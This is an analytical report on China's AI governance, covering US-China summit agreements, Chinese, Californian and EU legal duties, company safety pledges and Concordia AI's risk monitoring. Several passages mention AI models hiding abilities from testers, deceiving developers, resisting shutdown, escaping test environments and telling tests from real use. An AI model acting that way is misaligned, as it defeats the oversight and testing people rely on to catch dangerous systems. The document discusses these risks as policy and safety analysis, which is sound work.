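CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the summit, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The channel is the most practical result of the year's diplomacy. If an AI agent attacked an American hospital from a Chinese network, officials could use it to ask whether a government, a criminal or a runaway model was responsible before deciding how to respond. But the announcement doesn't specify important terms, such as which incidents count and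 how quickly a government must report them.

China's summary of the summit was more cautious than the White House's. In the Chinese summary, Xi told Trump that the two sides *can* continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The White House announced a dialogue channel on AI's risks and benefits and a further exchange in November, according to *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026). The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

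Analysts told ABC News that out-of-control AI or AI-assisted terrorism would hurt both countries, but that economic and military competition made substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said it is very hard for the two governments to take aggressive action together because both value AI as a way to compete.

### What "minimum guardrails" meant at Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The leaders did not discuss what the agreement requires, so neither country can break it, and developers in both countries have nothing to comply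 with.

Bessent announced the military understanding on television the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also gave a narrower version, that no *major* military operation should begin without a human being involved.

The difference matters for drones and missile defence. A system that picks its own targets during a battle would breach the first version but might comply with the second if a commander had ordered the attack. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each target or one who approves a long list in a few seconds. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

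The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. It quotes Xi as calling for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, so that AI "always remains under human control". In 2024, by contrast, the Chinese summary confirmed the point about nuclear weapons. China may accept the new points and have chosen not to publish them, but so far the only public evidence of them comes from American officials.

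Hours before he met Xi, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow measures that stifled the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, has the same wording and identifies no specific rule or new action in the remarks.

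Other outlets presented this as a rejection of global rules. Journal du Net's headline, *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026), used "globalist" where the pool reports had "robust". At the United Nations in September, Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His words in Shenzhen, as the pool recorded them, went further because they applied to strong regulation by a single country as well as by an international body.

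Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced American AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. Each government was also warning its public about the other's AI, even as the two leaders agreed that people should stay in control. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chen had described American models in much the same way two months earlier.

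### China's reply to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had also reduced its pace. The leaders of both American companies spoke to the UN Security Council on September 23. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises and, after that, a global alert system.

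The *Global Times*, a tabloid that belongs to the Party's main newspaper, attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic, The Straits Times reports. Chinese critics could point to Amodei's own announcement, in which, according to ABC News, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". A slowdown on those terms can look in Beijing like an attempt to keep Americans ahead. That suspicion does not answer the safety argument, though, because a proposal can serve its author's interests and still reduce a danger to everyone.

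Asia Times found similar suspicion before the Washington summit. Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. They expected more American controls and thought these would only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient.

Chinese officials and companies offer openness as the alternative. Xi called for open source and sharing in his Shanghai speech, and developers argue that security teams can inspect, adapt and run open-weight models for defence. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a good example. The company used GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.AI, to investigate the attack after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that the greater risk was a few companies and countries controlling AI.

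Openness helps defenders respond to an attack that has already happened, but it does less about a model that is itself dangerous. Version 3.0 of the Safety Framework partly acknowledges this weakness. Chinese leaders have acknowledged the danger that Amodei describes without accepting his remedy, and they have not offered to slow Chinese development in any of the eight statements since 2023.

### Costly commitment or inexpensive signal?

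Chinese leaders' language about human control may be a commitment that the government can't keep or abandon without giving something up. Or it may be a signal that requires almost no sacrifice and makes China look responsible. Leaders' sincerity does not settle the question, because a leader can fear a danger and still do little about it.

The Third Plenum decision and the Politburo session deserve more weight than the speeches abroad because they were addressed to Party officials, whose careers depend partly on carrying out such instructions. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would save its warnings for places like Davos and the United Nations. Senior officials have also met people who worry about losing control of AI. Concordia AI reports that in July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who often warns about this, met a vice-minister of science and Chen Jining, the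 Shanghai Party secretary and a member of the Politburo.

The diplomatic setting supports the other reading, because Xi gained from the comparison with Trump without having to restrict anything. Xi's words at the White House in September closely resembled what speakers including Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, had told the Security Council the day before. Roytburg observes that this let Beijing present itself as the responsible party, while Trump claimed that China shared his hands-off approach.

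Stronger evidence comes from what the government has made companies do. To control content, Chinese regulators delay launches, make companies rewrite their products and remove millions of items. They accept the burden on the industry because they care about the result. There is no public case of them accepting a similar burden to keep a model under human control. On this evidence, the leaders' statements about AI danger commit officials to study the problem, and so far they have placed very little burden on developers.

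That judgement would change if the life-cycle standards that the NDRC promised in November became mandatory and included tests for deception or resistance to shutdown. It would also change if the CAC publicly refused a filing number to a model that failed such tests.

The incident channel with Washington is another test of whether the Chinese government will act on its statements about human control. If a Chinese laboratory's model escaped and entered foreign systems, reporting it would embarrass the company and give American officials a new argument for chip controls. A government that reported it anyway would be accepting harm to its own interests to act on those statements, which none of the speeches has required.

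## Is any Chinese developer legally bound to guard against catastrophe?

No Chinese law requires a developer to test a model for catastrophic abilities, restrict its own staff's use of it or publish a plan for dealing with the danger. Some Chinese companies have such duties in Europe, because the EU AI Act applies to anyone who offers a large enough model there. In China they have signed pledges, and at least one has paid for outside tests. Since October 2026 they have also had to register certain AI technologies with the commerce ministry before sending them abroad.

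"Catastrophe" here means an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, the threshold Zhang and colleagues use in their study of AI emergencies in China.

### Six duties compared

A binding regime for frontier systems would need roughly six duties. The table shows which of them exist in China, California and the EU.

| Duty | Chinese law | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
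|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | No. Services that could sway the public need a security assessment (Interim Measures, Article 17), but it tests content | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and what they found | Yes, for models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
| Limits on internal use | No. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts internal models | No limit, but large developers send the state summaries of the risks | No specific limit |
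| Published safety plan | No | Yes, for large developers | No duty to publish; a voluntary code calls for a written framework |
| Incident reports | In part. Providers report illegal output and illegal use (Interim Measures, Article 14), and network operators report cybersecurity incidents (Cybersecurity Law) | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Yes, for serious incidents (Article 55) |
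| Protection of model weights | Only the general duties to secure networks and data | A large developer's plan must cover unreleased weights | Yes (Article 55) |
| Power to stop training or release | Officials can refuse or suspend a public service (Interim Measures, Articles 17 and 21), but have no express power over training | No | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

Chinese officials can keep a model off the market, which Californian officials cannot do under SB 53 (last row). But they exercise this power through a review that does not check for catastrophic abilities. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about the review because they think its numerical pass marks show that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. The marks measure how often a model produces forbidden content, though, so they are better evidence that regulators favor numerical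 standards than that they are ready to test for danger.

China's reporting duties would not cover some of the most useful warnings. If a model hid its abilities from testers but did not break into any system or write anything illegal, its behavior would probably not count as illegal output or a cybersecurity incident. California's law, by contrast, covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

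TC260's emergency guide of September 2025 goes further than the binding rules, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

### A hacking model, from training to download

Suppose a company in Hangzhou finishes training a model in May 2026 and discovers that the model can break into well-defended networks. Its engineers use the model until December, mostly to write code and find flaws in the company's own products. The company then publishes the weights online.

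While the company trains the model, data and privacy law limits what it may collect, and the ethics measures of April 2026 may require a committee to approve the project. The committee could ask about hacking, though the measures seem to focus more on effects on people's behaviour and health. No rule requires the company to measure the model's hacking ability or report it to the government.

The Interim Measures do not apply from May to December, because the company offers nothing to the public in that period. Chinese law forbids breaking into other people's networks, so an engineer who used the model to attack a competitor's network would be committing an offence. If the model attacked one without being told to, the duty to report network incidents would probably apply. It is much less clear that the company would have to report a model that escaped from a test environment but stayed within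 the company's own network.

Someone might also steal the weights during these months. The company must secure its systems like any other firm, but no rule sets a level of protection for weights. Officials have discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law of 2015, according to *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), a summary by the risk consultancy RANE of a July Reuters report.

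In December, the company probably does not have to file when it posts the weights, because posting a file is not running a service for the public. Officials could still try to apply the deep synthesis rules, which also impose duties on firms that supply the underlying technology. If the company launched a chatbot or an API on the same day, it would have to file and face the usual 31-risk test.

The rule most relevant to hacking comes from the commerce ministry (MOFCOM). On October 16, 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. The public had until November 15 to comment. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires exporters to register before exporting anything on the draft list, effective immediately and until the final catalogue takes effect. The duty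 covers sales of intellectual property, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and changes that put the technology under a foreign owner.

An open release also licenses the technology to foreigners, and companies seem to accept that the rule covers such releases. Six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Hangzhou company would therefore probably have to register if its technology is on the draft list. The main items on the form are the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, purpose and expected price. MOFCOM does not list safety tests among them.

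The final catalogue could matter more. Xinhua reports that the ministries plan to ban exports of "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation" and to require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. But companies that release AI technology as open source would get a licence automatically, almost as soon as they report the export. A model that is good at hacking can do both. If officials classed it under malicious code, the company could not lawfully let foreigners download it, which would rule out an ordinary open release. But the company could probably publish it within days if officials classed it under flaw discovery.

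A third possibility is that a general-purpose model falls under neither heading. In its published answers, the commerce ministry describes the list as precise and limited, with specific technical indicators for most entries. The ministry also exempts technology that is already public, so the control would no longer apply once the weights were published.

The company could sell the same hacking capability to foreigners through a paid API. The ministry's spokesperson, quoted by Xinhua, said that online access to a restricted model is not a technology export. This makes some sense for safety as well as trade, because a company can monitor how customers use an API and cut them off, but can do neither with published weights. Once the Hangzhou weights have spread, a Chinese firm that builds a public chatbot on them must still file, but a criminal who runs them on a private server will not.

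If training took more than 10²⁵ operations and the company offered the model in Europe, EU law would require it to test the model and reduce its systemic risks. This would be the company's clearest duty to deal with the hacking ability.

According to RANE, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, is almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Z.ai released its successor, GLM-5.3, in stages, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the weights were available to download by the time the ministries made their proposal. None of the rules described above required a staged release, so Z.ai's caution seems to have been its own choice or the result of a private conversation.

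### What companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release, to keep testing them for as long as they were in use, including by simulated attack, and to set up procedures for dealing with security flaws. A company could keep all of these promises by checking only for offensive text and leaks of personal data.

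An update in July 2025 asked companies to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed in 2024 signed the new version. Under the new wording, each company still decides which fields count, how to assess them and what to do about a bad result.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) convened the session at which companies updated the pledge. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the association's creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. The association gives Chinese experts on extreme risks a way to reach companies and foreign governments, but it has no power to make companies keep their promises.

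Three Chinese companies have made a much more demanding promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI joined 17 other firms in agreeing to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish their plans, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not yet published a plan.

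The most detailed Chinese plan came from outside the large companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a template for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead the developer to restrict further work on the model or withhold it from the public.

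One of the framework's red lines is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework pairs it with tests such as WMDP-Bio, which measures knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. It also sets thresholds for cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer that followed the framework would have to test the Hangzhou model for hacking, and could have to stop there. The framework is much stricter than anything in Chinese law, but it applies only to developers who choose it.

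### Who has published results

Only three of the 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but had not released the results.

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against extreme AI risks, sent a survey to nine companies for a report described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer it, and neither did two Western firms, xAI and France's Mistral. Reviewers found that protection against existential risks was the weakest category across the industry.

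DeepSeek has since become more open. It commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4 Pro 0813 model, and Concordia AI published the evaluation in November 2026 as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. According to the report, Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The two agreed on the fee in advance, so it did not depend on the results.

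Those terms are about as good as a paid evaluator can expect, although one that hopes for more work still has a reason to keep its client happy. "Systemic risk" is also the EU Act's term, so European law may be part of the reason for the study. If so, European rules led a Chinese company to do something that Chinese rules do not require. But DeepSeek could equally have wanted to reassure customers, and the title alone is not enough to establish the reason.

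### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also tests models without being asked. In November 2025 it launched a platform to monitor models from 15 leading developers, Chinese and foreign, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* calls it the first platform in China focused on catastrophic risks.

Concordia AI tests models on published benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some measure what a model can do, such as exploiting a software flaw or correcting a laboratory procedure. Others measure how safely it behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or resists 31 known methods of bypassing its safeguards. Each model receives a capability score and a safety score, and a risk index for each of the four areas. A very capable model can therefore have a low risk index if its safeguards are good.

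During the year before the first report, the highest risk index rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. The developers differed a good deal.

| Model family | Developer | Finding in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | OpenAI and Anthropic | Low risk in all four areas |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax | Early peaks in cyber, biological and chemical risk, then declines |
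| Hunyuan | Tencent | Steep rise in biological risk |
| Grok | xAI | Sharp rise in loss-of-control risk |

The results were mixed in both countries. Three Chinese model families had become safer in three of the areas, though no law required it, while an American family had the sharp rise in loss-of-control risk. But only Claude and GPT, both American, consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall, but scored notably lower on biology. The comparison probably overstates the safety of open models, because it cannot account for what happens after someone removes their safeguards.

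The gap between models' capabilities and their safeguards was most worrying in biology. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Yet only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions in one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

Loss of control is harder to measure this way. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning, because a dishonest model might misstate its abilities or intentions. On the honesty benchmark, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. But a model that lies in a test may never try to escape its operators. Good scores can also be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

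In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the monitoring platform at the World AI Conference on July 19, and announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Models had become much more capable by then, which probably explains part of the rise. The new version may also measure risk differently, so the rise does not show that models became several times more dangerous in a few months.

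Crossing one of Concordia AI's thresholds has no legal consequence in China. The developer does not have to reply, tell the CAC or delay its next release. Concordia's monitor also covers only models that outsiders can use, so it would not include the Hangzhou company's model until December, after months of internal use.

### Turning promises into emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues propose to close this gap using China's existing Emergency Response Law, which divides disaster management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Officials have therefore accepted that AI could cause an emergency, but have not told developers what to do beforehand.

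Under the proposal, regulators would require each frontier developer to have a frontier safety policy, a type of plan that Anthropic first published in 2023. In such a policy, the developer names the abilities that would be dangerous, says how it will test for them, and commits in advance to particular protections if a model reaches a threshold. Naming the thresholds and protections is part of the prevention phase, and regular testing is part of early warning. Zhang and colleagues compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes.

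For the Hangzhou company, such a policy might require it to keep any model that can break into a well-defended network on an isolated system, give access only to a few named employees, and not publish the model's weights. The main advantage of the idea is that the company would have had to commit to this in writing before May, when it did not yet have a valuable product to protect. Supporters also do not need to agree on how soon a catastrophe might come, because the restrictions apply only once a test shows that a model has this ability.

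Companies write their own safety policies and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to put the requirement into law. A law would help only if the regulator could judge whether the thresholds were sensible and the tests were conducted honestly, and Chinese agencies have little of that expertise.

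Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0 of the Safety Framework, observed that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding laws after its generative AI rules and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The 2026 rules on AI companions have since shown that the CAC will still write binding rules when a product worries it enough.

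### Would officials simply step in?

Some readers will object that a table of written duties leaves out the informal power of Chinese officials. Officials can summon a company's executives and delay a product without citing a legal provision, and companies depend on them for licences, land, electricity and subsidies. On this view, a laboratory with a dangerous model would do what officials told it to do, and a statute would add little.

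Recent events partly support this. In July 2026 officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The talks covered unreleased models, which the filing system does not reach. In October, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a new registration within a week. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, concludes that Beijing is letting the flow of open models continue while making clear that it can stop it.

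It is less certain what officials would use this power for. A contributor to DigiChina found it unclear whether the talk of restrictions came from concern about AI that does not follow human intentions or from fear of losing know-how to foreigners. The commerce ministry gave safety as one reason for the export list, citing software that writes and changes its own attack code. But an export control only stops technology from leaving the country, so the Hangzhou company could still use its model at home, and an accident there would be no less likely. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government insists on both development and security but has not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

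There is no public case of officials stopping a model because it might cause a catastrophe, which would be the best test of whether developers are bound to guard against one. Neither the CAC's 2026 enforcement announcements nor the accounts of the July talks include such a case. The nearest example in Zhang and colleagues is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. Regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and CNCERT warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. But the stated concern was data security, and private companies could keep using it.

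Chinese officials may have blocked a model in private, but other laboratories could not learn from such a decision what the limit is. American officials have also used informal pressure, and at least one case is public. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Informal power, like formal power, depends on information. The Commerce Department seems to have acted on another company's warning about a product already on sale when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. No Chinese rule requires a company to tell officials about a dangerous internal model. They might still hear about one from a worried employee, a rival or the company itself, and could then act within hours.

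## Why does China regulate AI as it does?

Chinese officials closely control what chatbots tell the public, but they require almost nothing of a laboratory that keeps its most capable model in-house. Observers offer four explanations: the Party may be protecting its rule, the government may be building an industry, China may be defending itself against the United States, or its leaders may fear accidents but have only begun to act on that fear. Each motive would lead officials to use their strongest powers in a different area, so where they have used those powers helps distinguish between the explanations.

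### The case for each explanation

Sheehan calls control over information the overriding goal of the early rules, because the Party thinks political and social stability depend on it. His best evidence is that the CAC regulated recommendation algorithms first, although they were not a leading subject in the worldwide debate on AI. The rules on them do not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". The government had also shown that it would accept large economic losses for control. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Singer and Sheehan point out that in the same years it wrecked for-profit tutoring, an industry worth tens of billions of dollars. The concern for stability now extends to employment. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that fear of mass job losses has, as far as he can tell, reached senior officials, and that the Party also worries about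 public anxiety.

Others put growth first. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, for example, warns that sharp swings in regulation frighten investors. On this view, good rules are ones companies can plan around. According to the Carnegie paper, economic growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The NDRC, the planning agency, gained influence over AI policy in those years and promoted reviews of how new regulations would affect business confidence. TC260's technical standards were still burdensome, but they made it clearer to developers how to comply.

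A third group of observers explains China's approach as a response to American policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, later spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", a remark that recalled the Opium Wars, according to openDemocracy. A country that fears dependence will want its own chips, models and engineers, and it may see American safety proposals as a trap. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think that both sides of the American debate over an AI slowdown want to contain China.

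The timing of official reactions supports this explanation. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and over 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found some Chinese press coverage of these statements but no official response. Chinese officials did respond within days of Dario Amodei's September essay, which also called for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on "distillation", or training a model on another model's output. They objected mainly to how Amodei wrote about China and said little about the slowdown itself.

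Singer, Elmgren and Guest make the best case that concern about accidents is real, though more for experts than for the government. They describe the scientists and advisers behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, as sincerely worried about catastrophe. They also give a reason why political leaders might share that worry. Chinese laboratories now build frontier systems, so an accident could begin in China, which may trouble leaders more than the failure of a foreign product that most Chinese people cannot use. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest think the government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international talks.

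### What each motive predicts

| Motive | What officials should bind hard | What they should leave open | Hardest fact to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting Party rule | Anything that reaches a mass audience | Internal and foreign use | The order to undo the sale of Manus, which was leaving the Chinese market |
| Building an industry | Little, and only through clear tests | Research, business tools, open-weight models | Unwritten negotiations during filing; the Manus order, which could scare founders |
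| Guarding against the United States | Ownership, know-how, staff and exports | Home-grown technology and its spread abroad | Political tests for chatbots that only Chinese people use |
| Fear of accidents | Dangerous abilities, internal models, publication of weights | Low-risk chatbots | Strict tests for chatbots and none for dangerous abilities |

The aim of protecting Party rule best explains the domestic rules, since whether a service must file depends on whether it could sway the public. That aim can also explain some leniency. The Carnegie paper suggests officials may have become less afraid of chatbots because a chatbot answers one person at a time. A forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions.

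The goal of economic growth explains the concessions the CAC made when it softened its chatbot rule in 2023. It explains the rest of the filing system less well, because companies' talks with officials follow no written procedure, so companies cannot plan around them.

Fear of accidents is the weakest explanation, because it predicts strict rules exactly where China has none. The CAC can move quickly when a danger matters enough to it, as it did when it issued binding rules on chatbots less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared. This weakens the argument that strict rules are missing only because the fear is recent and guidance usually comes before rules.

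Some rules, such as the protections for delivery riders and the ban on virtual partners for minors, fit none of the four motives well. Sheehan counts addressing AI's effects on ordinary people as a separate major goal that outsiders often overlook. He thinks many of the academics and officials who shape Chinese rules are much like their counterparts abroad, except that they have to avoid certain subjects.

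### Manus and the models China gives away

In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, a Singapore-based maker of AI agents with roots in Beijing. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) puts the price at $2 billion and reports that the sale closed the same month. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

Chinese authorities began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus in January. On April 27, 2026, the NDRC published a one-sentence statement that prohibited the purchase and required the parties to undo it. The statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under review measures that took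 effect in 2021. Officials also reportedly stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026).

By then Meta had already absorbed Manus into its operations. The two companies had to separate their technology, data and staff, and Meta set up an internal firewall in the meantime, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*. In August Manus announced that it would return to independence (China Daily, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026). Its original founders are running it again, according to TechNode. By October it was back in China's agent market (Yu, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, 2026).

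The NDRC gave no reason for the order, so observers have to infer one from what it did. Fear of accidents is an unlikely motive, because the order did not concern how the agent behaved. Control of information does not fit either, since Manus was about to stop serving Chinese users. Economic growth could be a reason for or against the order, because China kept a promising company, but founders now know that moving to Singapore may not free them to sell.

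Rivalry with the United States best explains China's order reversing a completed $2 billion purchase by one of America's largest companies. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, thinks Beijing wanted to signal that it would prevent talent, technology, data and capital from leaking out of priority industries. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the order mirrors American export controls and investment limits. Its severity also suggests rivalry. Officials issued it less than a month before President Trump was due in Beijing, and it was far harsher than the penalties in China's rules on AI companions, where the highest fine is about $30,000.

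Chinese companies publish some of their best models for anyone to download, including Americans. This is consistent with the Manus order because China loses different things in the two cases. Meta would have acquired the team, the product and whatever the team made next. Someone who downloads a DeepSeek model gets one finished model, while DeepSeek's engineers and plans stay in China.

Officials guard those engineers closely. According to the Carnegie paper, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before they meet DeepSeek's leaders and have told headhunters to stop recruiting from the company. Some employees have reportedly handed over their passports.

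Open-weight models also help Chinese industry. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* begins its account of them with two shocks in late 2022, the American chip controls and ChatGPT. Commentators then asked how Chinese developers could compete. Few provinces could afford to train a frontier system, but the Carnegie paper explains that provinces can build local applications cheaply on an open model. Censors lose little control, because a company that offers the public a chatbot built on an open model still has to go through the CAC.

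People who fear an AI catastrophe do not all want to restrict open models, although a government that mainly feared accidents would be expected to restrict them first, since nobody can recall published weights. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister of foreign affairs who publicly introduced CnAISDA, has defended open models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She concedes that they may be easier to misuse but argues that their transparency makes problems easier to detect. Her argument is reasonable for hidden faults, but it does not address the risk that a model working as intended could help someone make a weapon.

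The state's tolerance also has limits, since the export list proposed in October 2026 would ban sending abroad technology that generates malicious code.

### How an idea becomes a rule

Sheehan's 2023 study describes four influences on a Chinese AI rule. An event creates a problem, and Party ideology, including Xi's statements, affects how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about remedies. Ministries then compete to turn the remedies into a draft rule. Drafts often move back and forth between these groups.

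The 2023 chatbot rule, prompted by ChatGPT, went through this whole process. Scholars held roundtables and published suggestions for softening the CAC's strict draft. Baidu, which had released a chatbot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The NDRC became the second signatory, an important position because the order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence.

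According to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), academics have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the United States. They sit on the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese executives are less eager and less able than American ones to shape public debate. Academics have almost no freedom to discuss subjects such as Taiwan, but they can discuss AI fairly freely because much of it is technical and ministries have not spent decades defending positions on it.

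A finished rule therefore reflects several motives, and much of its content depends on who can insist on a point during the last round of drafting. In 2023 the supporters of growth removed the requirement for truthful output, while the CAC kept its bans on political content. No ministry has frontier safety as its main task, so nobody at that stage has a strong reason to insist on it.

### From scientists to official texts

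Chinese technical experts have discussed catastrophic risk since at least the late 2010s. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper arguing that if a machine with human-level or greater intelligence could improve itself, the default result would be catastrophe unless people prepared countermeasures. Gao advises the government and had lectured the Politburo on AI, so senior officials were likely to notice the paper.

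That September, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published a set of ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". The committee's chair was Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, one of China's most influential scholars of technology policy. Two years later, Xi used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative. The same month, Xue and Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, joined Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction.

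The shared wording is good evidence that Xi's advisers got the idea from scholars, but it does not show how the leaders understood it. The leaders had been calling for "controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's control over its own technology. The evidence grew stronger after the Party's Third Plenum in July 2024. An official from Jiangsu province, writing in the Party's main newspaper about the plenum's call for AI oversight, asked for research into keeping general-purpose large models controllable.

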